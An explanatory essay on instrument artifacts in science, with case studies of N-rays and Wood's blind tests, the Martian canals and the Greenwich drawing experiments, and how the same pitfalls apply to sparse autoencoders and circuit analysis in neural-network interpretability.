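# Instrument artifacts mistaken for real phenomena, and the tests that expose them

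## What an instrument artifact is and where artifacts arise

An instrument artifact is a result that comes from the observer, the instrument, the preparation of the specimen or the analysis, but that investigators wrongly attribute to the thing they are studying. In everyday English an artifact is an object that people have made, and the scientific sense keeps this idea of making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experimenters sometimes use the word for results that are not manifestations of natural phenomena. Microscopes, telescopes, brain scanners, questionnaires, statistical programs and the tools researchers now use to study the insides of artificial neural networks can all produce artifacts.

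### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, drew the distinction from which most philosophical discussion of artifacts starts. Data are the records that a particular set-up yields, such as thermometer readings, photographs or test scores. Phenomena are the stable features of the world for which data are evidence and which theories are meant to explain. For example, repeated thermometer readings of the melting point of a single lead sample differ slightly, because each depends on the workings of the thermometer, the moment at which the observer looks and other factors. The experimenter averages these data to infer the phenomenon, lead's melting point, and reports an estimate, say 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees Celsius.

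Artifacts arise in that inference. Woodward (1989) observed in *Data and Phenomena* that errors in the data themselves are mostly simple: someone misreads a dial, transposes two digits or, at worst, invents the numbers. Claims about phenomena can fail in subtler ways, since many causes besides the phenomenon shape every record. When physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, detected an interaction called the weak neutral current in 1973, their data were about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks, of which they took roughly 100 as evidence. Other interactions could leave tracks that looked the same, so the physicists could have drawn the wrong conclusion from those 100 even though the photographs were genuine.

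An American team found the same interaction with electronic detectors, in 8 of about 330 records. Bogen and Woodward expect a real phenomenon to be detectable like this, by different procedures that all reveal it through quite different data. If an effect appears in only one specialised body of data, or changes character with the detection method, they suspect an artifact. Woodward adds that a real phenomenon should become easier to find as experimenters improve their methods, and he gives parapsychology as a field where the alleged effects become harder to detect. Both are only grounds for suspicion, since a real effect might be detectable for years by only one delicate instrument.

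### Artifacts as failed inferences

Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, treats an experimental result as the conclusion of an inference that rests on assumptions. The result is an artifact when one of those assumptions is false but the researchers believe they have made sure that it holds. Her main example is a 1988 experiment by Strack and colleagues on facial feedback, the idea that smiling strengthens the emotion that goes with it. Volunteers rated how funny some cartoons were while holding a pen either between their teeth, which contracts the muscles used in smiling, or in pursed lips. The teeth group gave slightly higher ratings. To conclude that the muscles act directly on the feeling, the experimenters had to assume that the pen moved the right muscles, that the ratings measured felt amusement, and that nothing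 else, such as a wish to please the experimenter, had raised the ratings.

Philosopher Carl Craver and anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen, both at Washington University in St. Louis, define an artifact in two parts, which WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result* explains for general readers. The causal part is that a stray process interferes with the chain that should run from the thing under study to the record. The pragmatic part is that what counts as a stray process depends on what the investigator wants to learn. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on an ultrasound image. An anatomist would call the sparkles artifacts because the kidney contains no sparkles, but a medical researcher looking for stones would call them a result because something in the kidney is scattering the sound in a distinctive way.

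So nobody can settle whether the sparkles are an artifact until someone makes a claim about them. An artifact can also be a real effect credited to the wrong cause. A physical process put the sparkles on the screen, and an anatomist who drew them into a picture of the kidney would be wrong only about their origin. Similarly, a volunteer who inflates a rating to please the experimenter really has given a higher rating.

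An artifact can also be repeatable. Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and Feest points out that an instrument can meet this standard even when nobody knows what it measures. She calls data reliable only if they have the right causal history. In the standard method for measuring the melting point of lead, for example, the temperature sensor sits outside a thin tube that holds the powdered metal. Bogen and Woodward note that the small gap between them guarantees some discrepancy between the sample's temperature and the reading. If the gap shifts every reading the same way, averaging a thousand readings will reduce the random error but not the shift, and the result will be very precise but wrong. Another laboratory using the same kind of tube will get the same wrong result.

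### Four sources

Artifacts can come from the observer. In the 1920s Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge and a rival group in Vienna disagreed over whether elements such as carbon emit protons when alpha particles strike them. Both groups relied on people who counted tiny flashes of light through a low-powered microscope. The Cambridge group tested the observers and found that even trained ones could not reliably tell a proton's flash from an alpha particle's. Observers can also see what they expect to see, as when French physicists reported N-rays, a radiation that does not exist, and astronomers drew canals on Mars.

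An artifact can come from the instrument, as when an ultrasound scanner produces sparkles in the image of a kidney, or from the preparation of the specimen. A neuroanatomist has to slice, stain and mount tissue before its structure becomes visible, and these steps leave marks that look like parts of nerve cells. The bacterial mesosome, which researchers took for a new component of the cell, was a side effect of how they prepared samples for the electron microscope.

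Finally, artifacts can arise in the analysis. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, the researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

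It is unclear how far such a classification can be relied on. In *Towards a Typology of Experimental Errors*, Hon thought that sorting errors into types could help people study them, yet he opened the paper with the mathematician Augustus De Morgan's 1847 remark that no such classification existed and perhaps none ever could. Bogen and Woodward also think the causes of observational error are too varied for a single general account. The four sources are best treated as a list of places to look for artifacts. They also overlap. For example, an ambiguous stain is more likely to mislead an observer who hopes to see something.

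### Two errors and the trade between them

An investigator can mistake an artifact for a real phenomenon, or dismiss a real phenomenon as an artifact (a false dismissal). With the same evidence, raising the standard of proof for accepting a phenomenon as real makes the first error less likely but the second more likely, and lowering it does the opposite.

With the same data, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. Imagine a brain scan with 10,000 locations, none of which responds to anything. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 500 of them. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which holds the chance of even one false alarm to about 5%. Now add a location that does respond, with an average signal three times the noise in its measurement. If the noise follows a bell curve, the uncorrected test will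 detect this location about 85% of the time, and the corrected test about 6%. Collecting four times as much data would double the signal relative to the noise, and the corrected test would then detect the location about 92% of the time, so more data can reduce both kinds of error.

Critics can also wrongly dismiss a real finding as an artifact by demanding an explanation too early. Dan-Cohen became interested in artifacts while observing a laboratory at Princeton. WashU reports that two synthetic biologists there struggled for months to convince reviewers that their main finding was a result at all. They did not know exactly how they had created something new, and part of their claim was that they did not need to know. Woodward's argument gives that claim some support. He holds that data can be reliable evidence for a phenomenon even when nobody understands in detail how the data came about,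 so long as the experimenters have dealt with confounding causes and background noise. The lack of an explanation is therefore a weak reason to call a finding an artifact, and a specific rival cause that would produce the same data is a much better one.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a result favours one view over the other. It is the probability of the result if the phenomenon is real, divided by its probability if the result is an artifact. Suppose that a result appears 90% of the time when the phenomenon is real and 30% of the time when it is not:

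$$\frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3$$

Seeing the result triples the odds that the phenomenon is real, whatever they were beforehand. Someone who started at odds of one to four (a 20% chance) moves to three to four (about 43%), so the claim is still more likely false than true. Failing to see the result would have changed the odds more, cutting them to a seventh of what they were, because that happens 10% of the time if the phenomenon is real and 70% of the time if it is not.

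Running the experiment again justifies multiplying by three a second time only if the second run could have gone wrong independently of the first. If a stain creates the structure, another slide with the same stain will show it whether or not living cells contain it, so the second ratio is close to 1.

Investigators rarely know either probability in advance, and much of the work of exposing artifacts is estimating them. They can estimate the 30% with a null test, in which they run the full procedure where they know the phenomenon is absent. They can estimate the 90% by planting a known signal repeatedly and counting how often the procedure finds it.

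### Instruments for reading neural networks

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, determines its numerical settings, called weights. A language model's input is text cut into short pieces called tokens. For each token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, or vector, called the activation. Anyone who can run the network can record its activations exactly. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model with 26 layers, each activation in the main channel between layers holds 2,304 numbers. These numbers are not labeled, and single units (neurons) often respond to several unrelated concepts.

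A feature is a property that the network is claimed to represent, for example that the current passage is legal prose. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than an activation has numbers. Each feature has its own direction, which is a fixed pattern across all of those numbers, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the few features present at that moment. To read the features, one would have to work out which directions were added together.

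Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to attempt this. An SAE is a small, separate network that rebuilds activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form. An encoder converts the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of strengths $\mathbf{z}$, nearly all of them zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

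Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$ are learned numbers, and $f$ is a function that sets many of the values to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions $\mathbf{d}_j$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant learned offset:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

Each unit $j$, together with its direction, is a latent. There are usually many more latents than numbers in the activation. For Gemma-2-2B Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 of them, 32 for every number, and set targets of between 80 and 320 active at a time. Training looks for the settings that make the following quantity small, averaged over many activations:

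$$\sum_{i} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{j} |z_j|$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the strengths, weighted by $\lambda$, and it pushes the SAE to use few latents and to use them weakly. Some variants instead limit the number of active latents directly.

An activation of just two numbers, (2, 2), shows what this objective rewards. Latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild it perfectly with strengths of 2 and 2, which sum to 4. A single latent along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds it equally well with a strength of about 2.83, so the penalty favours the single latent because its total is lower. No term in the formula depends on whether the network represents one property here or two that happened to occur together.

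Researchers name a latent by reading the passages that activate it most, or they have a language model write a description and score how well that description predicts the latent's activity. Early SAEs on small models yielded latents that seemed to stand for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Naming a latent does not establish that it corresponds to a feature of the network, and Korznikov and colleagues stress that for a real language model there is no list of the true features to check it against.

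A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as simple arithmetic. To find one, they switch components off or overwrite their activations, and record whether the output changes. This method can lead them to falsely dismiss a component that matters, because networks often contain redundant pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which researchers disabled a component and the behaviour survived because other parts compensated.

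All of these tools are instruments in the same sense as a microscope with its stains, since nobody can recognize legal prose by looking at 2,304 unlabelled numbers. Researchers choose the texts and the layer, pass the activations through an SAE whose size and penalty they have set, and then score or read the output, so each of the four sources of artifacts has a counterpart here. The recorded activations are data in Bogen and Woodward's sense, and "this network represents legal prose" is a claim about a phenomenon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of why the distinction matters. A simple classifier trained on a network's activations may be able to tell whether some concept is present in the input. This establishes that the activations contain the information, but researchers would be wrong to report it as evidence that the network itself computes the concept.

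## N-rays and the blind removal of the supposed cause

In a blind test, the person reporting the result does not know which condition is present. In a famous example from September 1904, the American physicist Robert Wood visited René Blondlot's laboratory at the University of Nancy in France and secretly altered the apparatus while Blondlot and his assistant were taking readings. They were studying N-rays, an invisible radiation that Blondlot had announced the year before and named after the city. N-rays do not exist, though many researchers had reported seeing their effects.

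### What Blondlot claimed

Blondlot was a skilled experimenter. He had measured the speed of electrical signals in wires, which meant timing intervals shorter than 1/150,000 of a second, and the French Academy of Sciences had given him two prizes. *Os “Raios N” de René Blondlot*, by the historian Martins, traces how he arrived at N-rays. In early 1903 Blondlot wanted to know whether X-rays are polarised, meaning that they vibrate in only one direction. His detector was a small spark between two metal points, which seemed to brighten when the rays fell on it. He then put a quartz prism in the beam and moved the spark to one side, and the spark still brightened. Other physicists had failed to bend X-rays with prisms, so Blondlot concluded that the X-ray tube was also giving off something else.

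Blondlot also ran sensible controls. When he turned the prism round, or replaced it with a flat plate of quartz, the spark did not brighten, so the quartz was apparently not just scattering radiation in all directions. But he judged the brightness by eye and knew each time which piece of quartz was in the beam.

Blondlot soon had two more detectors: a small gas flame and a patch of phosphorescent calcium sulfide, which glows faintly in the dark. With all three, an observer looked at a dim light and judged whether it had become slightly brighter. Blondlot reported N-rays from gas lamps, hot silver and the Sun. He also reported that they passed through aluminium, wood and black paper, but not through lead or a single wet cigarette paper. His colleague Augustin Charpentier reported N-rays from muscles and nerves. Jean Becquerel, whose father had discovered radioactivity, claimed that metals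 gave off fewer N-rays when treated with chloroform or ether.

In January 1904 Blondlot reported that an aluminium prism split N-rays into eight components. He measured the refractive index of one component (how strongly the metal bends it) as 1.48, and a lens at three different distances gave 1.50, 1.49 and 1.48. John Burke, a Cambridge physicist who had failed to see the rays, thought Blondlot's measurements of their wavelength left little doubt that the effect was objective.

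The agreement was weaker evidence than Burke supposed, because Blondlot's laboratory took all of these readings by eye, and anyone who knew the first set could work out where the next maxima of brightness should be. The new wavelengths were also more than 10,000 times shorter than the roughly 0.2 mm that Georges Sagnac had calculated from Blondlot's first lens measurements.

### Who saw the rays and who did not

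Counts of the confirming papers differ, probably because the writers were not counting the same things. Hines (1996), in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, gives at least 30 in less than a year. The Spectator (1907) gives 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906, MIT Libraries' *Year 44* gives nearly 300 articles by 1906, and APS's *September 1904* mentions hundreds. Martins reprints monthly figures from a 1907 survey that add up to 122 favourable and 49 unfavourable papers. The total of 171 is close to The Spectator's 176, so The Spectator's count probably included papers by sceptics.

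The 122 favourable papers were not all independent confirmations. In the first half of 1904 the French Academy's journal carried 53 papers on N-rays, and more than half came from Nancy, where N-rays were first reported.

Good physicists elsewhere saw nothing. Heinrich Rubens, a German authority on infrared radiation, told colleagues in September 1903 that he had spent a long time on the experiments and had written to Blondlot for advice, without success. Three others at the same discussion had also failed. That November, Blondlot replied to such reports in general terms, writing that some people saw the brightening at once while others needed practice. This may be true of faint lights, but it made failures hard to count against the rays, because anyone could blame a failure on the observer.

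Another German physicist, Otto Lummer, proposed an explanation for what the successful observers saw. The retina has two kinds of light-sensitive cell, cones and rods, and the rods respond better to dim light. If the eye moves slightly, the image of a faint object can shift from an area with both kinds of cell to an area with only rods, and the object will seem to brighten although its light has not changed. Blondlot's instructions probably encouraged this, because they advised observers to look diffusely, without fixing their attention on the glowing object. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, who visited Nancy and saw no effect, said he had been unable to follow this advice.

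Lummer argued that the observers really did experience a brightening but wrongly attributed it to rays. His explanation does not account for the timing of the brightening, such as its appearance when someone removed a lead screen. Explaining the timing requires something like expectation, and the Italian physicist Enrico Salvioni found evidence of it in his own observations. He spent months trying to see N-rays and eventually recorded 50 or 60 maxima within 20 cm. In July 1904 he reported that the bright and dim positions remained when he turned off the lamp, took away the lens or put lead in the way. When he took precautions against suggestion, the changes became less distinct. He published this null test two months before Wood went to Nancy.

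### Wood's visit

Rubens encouraged Wood to make the trip after a scientific meeting in Cambridge. Wood spent about three hours in the laboratory and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, published on 29 September 1904, which Hines reprints in full. He did not name Blondlot or Nancy, though readers soon knew which laboratory he meant.

In the first demonstration, Wood's hosts told him that the spark dimmed noticeably when someone put a hand in the path of the rays. Wood could see no change, which they attributed to his eyesight. He then asked them to watch the screen and say when he put his hand in the path. They never answered correctly, and they reported changes from bright to dark while his hand was still. This test did not depend on Wood's eyesight, and it showed that the observers' reports did not follow whether his hand was in the path, although he did not say how many trials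 he ran.

The next experiment used an aluminium prism in a dark room. The observers moved a narrow line of phosphorescent paint across the supposed spectrum with a fine screw and noted where it brightened. At some point Wood took the prism away, but the observers went on locating the maxima and minima as before. Without the prism, nothing was bending the rays or spreading them out, so the positions must have come from something else, such as memory, expectation or the feel of the screw.

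Wood also asked them to use the painted line to tell whether he had placed the prism's refracting edge to the left or to the right. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue.

Someone who is guessing has a one in eight chance of getting all three trials wrong and the same chance of getting all three right, so this test was too short to vindicate the observers even if they had succeeded. Their failure is still evidence against the claim that the effect was easy to see. Someone who could judge the prism correctly 95% of the time would get all three wrong only once in 8,000 tests, so the result is 1,000 times more likely from a guesser. But if the rays were real and the observers were too tired to see them, they would also have been guessing, and the result would be equally likely whether or not the rays existed (a likelihood ratio of 1).

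Fatigue can make an observer overlook something real, but it cannot explain why an observer would still see the usual maxima in the usual places after the prism, their supposed cause, had been removed. The unchanged readings are therefore much stronger evidence against N-rays than the three wrong answers.

The last tests used a steel file, which supposedly gave off N-rays and made faint objects look clearer. Wood held the file behind his back while he moved his arm towards and away from a screen with luminous spots, and his host described the usual changes. The test was weak under the believers' own assumptions, because Charpentier had reported that working muscles emit N-rays, so Wood's arm might have counted as a source.

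The version with a clock was a better test. Wood's host said he could see the hands of a dimly lit clock when the file was near his eyes, but not when it was removed. The room was too bright for Wood to remove the file unnoticed, so he secretly swapped it for a piece of wood of the same size and shape. The host still reported the improvement. Blondlot had listed compressed wood as a source of N-rays, but ordinary wood supposedly gave off none. Like a dummy pill in a drug trial, the substitute removed the supposed cause, the steel, without changing what the observer saw or expected.

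Wood had one objection that did not depend on anyone's eyesight. The rays passed through a slit about 3 mm wide before they reached the prism, yet the observers claimed that moving the painted line by less than 0.1 mm took it from bright to dim. A prism bends each component of a beam as a whole, so each component should arrive as a strip at least about 3 mm wide. Two such strips with centres 0.1 mm apart overlap across 97% of their width and would look like a single band. Blondlot's side told Wood that such fine separation from so wide a slit was one of the astonishing properties of the rays.

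The physicist C. Schenck made a similar calculation from Blondlot's published figures. A slit 5 mm wide and 14 cm from the lamp lets through a beam that spreads by about 2 degrees, but two of the components Blondlot said he had separated were only 1.5 degrees apart. According to Martins, Blondlot never answered him.

### How far to trust Wood's account

Wood described removing the prism in one sentence of his 1904 letter. He did not list the readings or say how often he repeated the trick, and nobody else was there to check on him. Later writers added details. According to Penny's *The Blondlot Bombshell* (1991), Wood put the prism back before the lights came on, while MIT Libraries says he slipped it into his pocket. Tes' *Historic Blunders* adds that the assistant noticed Wood replacing the prism, thought he was removing it, and then failed to see any rays. If so, the assistant's reports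 followed belief about the prism both when it was missing and when it was in place. But this story does not appear in Wood's letter, so it should carry little weight.

Martins asks whether Wood, who admitted that he had arrived in a doubting frame of mind, might have exaggerated in his letter, left out experiments that worked or even invented some of the facts. In 1993, the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore also questioned whether Wood's account deserves its place as a model test. Martins offers no positive evidence that Wood made anything up, and Salvioni had already found the same thing with his own lamp switched off, so the general result is believable. But nobody can now check how closely the readings matched with and without the prism.

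Wood's influence is also easy to overstate. Hines calls the letter the beginning of the end, and quotes the historian Mary Jo Nye (1980), who found only one confirming report to the Academy in the years that followed. But the monthly figures in Martins's study suggest that the decline had begun earlier. Favourable papers fell from an average of 13 a month in the first half of 1904 to 10 in July, then to one each in August and September. The summer holidays explain only some of this drop, since French scientific output normally fell by about 40% in those months. Martins attributes the decline more to Salvioni's work, to disbelief at the claims about anaesthetised metals, and to Henri Piéron, a 23-year-old psychologist who was attacking N-ray research in the *Revue Scientifique*, a popular French science magazine.

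### Why the photographs did not settle it

Blondlot also had evidence that seemed not to depend on the eye. N-rays did not affect photographic plates directly, but they supposedly brightened the spark, which he could photograph. He exposed one half of a plate to the spark for five seconds with the rays blocked, then the other half for five seconds with the rays present, and kept alternating for 100 seconds. In 39 of 40 experiments, the half exposed with the rays present came out stronger. Poincaré, who had seen no effect with his own eyes, found the photographs convincing.

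Wood raised two difficulties. He estimated that the spark's brightness varied by about 25% from moment to moment. The person who shifted the plate by hand every five seconds also knew which half was supposed to be brighter, so he might unconsciously have exposed that half a little longer. An extra quarter of a second each time would give it 5% more light.

These objections are not equally strong. A flickering spark adds noise, which should favour each half about equally often, so it cannot explain why 39 of 40 results went in the same direction. Such a consistent pattern requires an influence that changes with the condition, and a person who knows the condition is an obvious candidate.

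Blondlot responded to the criticism in November 1904 by describing an arrangement that recorded the exposure times on a rotating drum. He deliberately gave the half without rays about a second more exposure. He and a colleague, C. Gutton, made 12 plates this way, alternating the side on which wet paper blocked the rays. All 12 came out stronger on the side with the rays.

If the records are accurate, this rules out the timing error. Chance is also a poor explanation, since it would produce 12 out of 12 only once in 4,096 times. But Blondlot and Gutton still knew which side was which, and this could have affected how they adjusted the spark or developed the plates. Blondlot had called adjusting the spark the most delicate part of the work, and he recommended developing the plates slowly to watch the stronger image appear first.

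It could also have affected which plates they kept. Piéron later claimed that only a handful of plates among hundreds were favourable, although Martins says this is inaccurate. Burke suspected that the lead screen was disturbing the spark electrically, but Blondlot had also compared lead with zinc and pure water with salt water. Zinc and salt water supposedly let the rays through. When Burke tried the experiment in Cambridge, his two images always looked the same. It remains unclear why the images differed in Nancy.

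### The test that Wood proposed

Wood ended his letter by proposing a test that would have addressed all of these suspicions about the exposure. It uses two screens, each made of thin aluminium sheets with paper between them and wax sealing the edges. One screen contains wet paper, which should block N-rays, and the other contains dry paper, which should let them through. One person changes the screens and keeps a record. A second person, who does not know which screen is in place, exposes a dozen or more plates. Wood wanted the same screen to stay in place for two or three exposures in a row at least once, so that the second person could not assume that the screens alternated.

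Suppose that someone then sorts 12 plates into "wet" and "dry" by how dark they are. If the rays do not exist, each answer has an even chance of being right, and the probability of getting all 12 is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{12} = \frac{1}{4096}$$

There are 12 ways to get exactly 11 right and 66 ways to get exactly 10 right, so the probability of at least 10 is

$$\frac{66 + 12 + 1}{4096} = \frac{79}{4096} \approx 1.9\%$$

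If the method worked as well blind as Blondlot said it did when he knew the condition (39 times in 40), the sorter would get at least 10 right 99.7% of the time. A pass would be about 50 times more likely if the rays were real than if they were not, and a failure would be more than 300 times more likely if they were not real than if they were. One day's work could have given a reasonable person strong evidence for or against the rays, but three guesses about a prism were too few to do so.

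The calculation assumes that the first person chooses the screen by coin toss before each exposure. If he instead used each screen exactly six times and the sorter knew this, a sorter who was only guessing would get every plate right once in 924 times rather than once in 4,096. Wood also did not say who should develop and sort the plates. That person, like the one exposing them, would have to be kept from knowing the record.

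Blondlot never submitted to a test of this kind. He declined Piéron's invitation to take part in controlled experiments. Penny reports that a French journal published in 1905 the design for a decisive experiment, and that Blondlot turned it down in 1906 as too simplistic, saying "let each one form his own opinion about N-rays".

He did agree to repeat the prism experiment for Éleuthère Mascart, a leading authority on optics, who published the results in January 1906. Four observers, including Blondlot and Mascart, each moved the detector and noted where it brightened. For one maximum, they reported positions of 391.5, 393, 392 and 391 mm. Critics suggested that the earlier observers had influenced the later ones, who perhaps remembered how many times the handle had turned. Martins thinks this implausible, since they would have had to memorise a whole sequence of turns. He may be right, but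 Mascart's report describes no trial without the prism, which would have been far more informative than a fourth observer.

### Covert tests and agreed tests

Wood used two kinds of blind test during his visit. The observers knew he was testing them when he put his hand in the path of the rays and when he changed the prism's orientation, but not when he removed the prism or swapped the file.

Observers who do not know about a test behave as they normally do, so a secret test reveals the habits that produced the published results. They have no reason to become unusually cautious, and they cannot blame a failure on nerves. In some tests, observers do not even know what question is being studied, as in the experiments with test drawings during the dispute over the Martian canals.

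The disadvantage of a secret test is that readers must trust the tester. Wood knew when the prism was missing, expected the observers to fail, and alone decided what counted as unchanged readings. Readers who distrust him have no record to check. An agreed test can include a second record-keeper and a passing score fixed in advance, so the losing side has less to dispute afterwards. But the person being tested has to consent. Earlier in September 1904, at a congress in Belgium, Piéron challenged another N-ray researcher, Lambert, to say when a source was approaching a screen, and Lambert declined because he was tired.

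Wood's sealed screens would have kept most of the advantages of both. Blondlot could have objected to any detail of the set-up before the test began, and he would have known that some exposures had no N-rays. The only thing he would not have known is which ones.

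## The Martian canals and tests of what observers draw

The Martian canals were long, straight, dark lines that many astronomers reported on Mars between 1877 and the early twentieth century, but they do not exist. In 1902 and 1903, J. E. Evans and the astronomer E. Walter Maunder showed discs with small markings to schoolboys in Greenwich, who drew the same kind of line without knowing that the discs had anything to do with Mars. Expectation is still an obvious possible cause of the canal drawings, as it was with N-rays, because most of the astronomers who made them had seen earlier maps. But the boys' drawings show that keeping observers ignorant does not remove errors that arise from human vision.

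### From Schiaparelli's lines to Lowell's canals

Mars is easiest to study at opposition, when the Earth passes between it and the Sun. This happens about every two years, but some oppositions bring the planets much closer together than others. In 1877 they were about 35 million miles (56 million km) apart, and the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli drew the best map of Mars yet made. It showed many lines joining the dark areas (O'Brian 1991, *Martian waterways*). Schiaparelli called them *canali*, which can mean channels or canals. In his drawings of 1879 and 1881 the lines were straighter and narrower, and some had become parallel pairs.

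Other astronomers thought at first that Schiaparelli had simplified something more complicated. But he had a high reputation for his work on meteors, and many who could not see the lines blamed their own skill. Other observers confirmed the lines in 1886, and by 1890 astronomers generally accepted them. Moving air makes the image of Mars shimmer, so details are sharp only for moments, and an observer has to decide which glimpses to record. Anyone who knew Schiaparelli's map knew which glimpses to record as canals, so the confirmations were less independent than they looked.

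Percival Lowell, a wealthy Bostonian, built an observatory at Flagstaff, Arizona, to study the supposed canals on Mars. According to Sheehan's *The Planet Mars*, Lowell told the Boston Scientific Society on 22 May 1894 that the lines were probably the work of intelligent beings, nine days before he first looked at Mars from Flagstaff. On 19 June he wrote, "With the best will in the world I can certainly see no canals." By August he was drawing them in large numbers. He thought Mars was drying out and its inhabitants had built canals to carry meltwater from the poles. He took the visible lines to be strips of irrigated vegetation, 2 to 30 miles wide and sometimes more than 2,000 miles long.

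### What the telescopes could resolve

Light spreads out slightly as it passes through a telescope's aperture, so even a perfect telescope turns each point on Mars into a small blurred disc. Two points merge if the angle between them is smaller than about

$$\theta = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda}{D}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $D$ is the diameter of the aperture and $\theta$ is in radians. According to C-LAB's *Exploding the Myth of "Flagstaff Seeing"* (2008), Schiaparelli was using an 8.6-inch (22 cm) telescope in 1877. For light in the middle of the visible range, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres,

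$$\theta = 1.22 \times \frac{5.5\times10^{-7}}{0.22} \approx 3.05\times10^{-6}\ \text{radians} \approx 0.6\ \text{arcseconds}$$

An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. At 56 million km, 0.6 arcseconds corresponds to about 170 km on the surface of Mars. An 83 cm telescope would reduce this to about 45 km, but only in perfectly steady air. The atmosphere often blurs an image by about an arcsecond, or 270 km at that distance, and on such nights the larger telescope has little advantage.

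Lowell's strips, roughly 3 to 50 km wide, were far below Schiaparelli's limit but could still have been visible. The limit applies to telling two points apart, and a much narrower line can still darken the image enough to be noticed if it is long. Lowell tested this with a telegraph wire less than 2 mm thick. His observers could see it against the sky from 1,800 feet away, where it was only about 0.7 arcseconds wide, although the unaided eye needs a far larger gap to separate two points. But an observer cannot tell whether something below the limit is a continuous line, a row of spots or a ragged streak, since all three blur into the same mark.

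### The schoolboys at Greenwich

Evans and Maunder (1903), in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars*, tested whether unbiased observers would draw a network of fine lines when no lines were there. They ran 13 experiments at the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich. The boys, mostly aged 12 to 14, did not know what Mars looks like through a telescope. Usually about 20 of them sat at measured distances from a disc three to six inches across and copied it into a circle on paper. Evans and Maunder told them to draw everything they could see and were sure of, gave no hint about lines or dots, and watched to make sure nobody copied a neighbour.

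They varied the markings on the disc to compare three explanations of the canals. N. E. Green had suggested that canals were the edges between regions of slightly different shades. Maunder himself had proposed in 1894 that the eye merges details too small to see separately. B. W. Lane's experiments suggested that the outlines of the large bright regions were enough to make people imagine lines between them.

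Lane's explanation got little support. In Experiment 7, 19 boys copied a disc that showed several of the large dark regions, and none drew a canal. Small dots had more effect. The disc in Experiment 1 had six dots, and five of the six boys sitting 35.5 feet away joined some of them with fine straight lines. None of the 14 boys who sat nearer or farther away did. For Experiment 6, Evans and Maunder copied the round spots that Lowell called oases from one of his maps and added three short, faint canals. All 20 boys drew canals that were not on the disc.

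The most detailed results come from Experiments 8 to 11, which used a single disc based on a drawing by Schiaparelli. Evans and Maunder left out his canals and put in small irregular marks at random, along with some winding lines like rivers. Thirty-nine boys copied the disc, and 16 boys later copied it again from closer seats. These 55 drawings gave the following counts:

| Distance (feet) | Drawings | Canals drawn | Canals per boy |
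|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 17 | 8 | 26 | 3.25 |
| 19 | 5 | 16 | 3.20 |
| 23 | 9 | 36 | 4.00 |
| 25.5 | 3 | 15 | 5.00 |
| 28.5 | 8 | 21 | 2.63 |
| 33.5 | 9 | 15 | 1.67 |
| 37.5 | 11 | 14 | 1.27 |

From 25.5 feet, the disc looked about as large as Mars would have looked in 1877 through a telescope magnifying 170 times. Evans and Maunder explained the rise and fall by how well the boys could see the small marks. Boys at the front could see what the marks were, and most boys at the back could not see them at all. Those in between could see that something was there but not its shape, and they drew lines.

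The peak of 5.00 is unreliable because it comes from three boys, all of whom were drawing the disc for the second time, and repetition tended to increase the number of canals. Without them, the boys at 23 feet would still have the highest average. The figures for the nearest seats are also puzzling. Evans and Maunder wrote that boys at 17 feet were too close to confuse any details, yet the table gives them more than three canals each. Evans and Maunder may have counted winding marks that a boy drew roughly where Schiaparelli had mapped a canal.

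### Agreement, practice and real lines

Three boys drew a short canal that was neither on the disc nor, apparently, on Schiaparelli's maps. Evans and Maunder named it "Allen's Canal" after the boy who first drew it. Eleven boys drew a line in place of a shaded patch, and only three clearly showed the patch. On the whole, the boys agreed more about the canals than about the broad features of the disc, so anyone judging only from the drawings would have concluded that the canals were their most reliable feature.

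The boys agreed because they were looking at the same small marks, and human eyes blur small marks in much the same way. Agreement between observers is good evidence against mistakes peculiar to one person, such as carelessness or a speck in the eye, but poor evidence against a mistake that most people would make from the same seat. A fourth boy drawing Allen's Canal would have added almost nothing to the evidence. The same applies to astronomers who looked at Mars through similar telescopes, even if they had never seen each other's maps.

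Practice did not help either. Seven boys who moved to the back row after drawing the disc from nearer seats saw far more canals than the boys who had started there. Memory probably accounts for part of this, though one of the seven added a canal he had not drawn before. The boys who copied the main features most faithfully also tended to draw the most canals. Lowell often said it took a trained eye to see the canals, but this would be true whether or not the canals were real.

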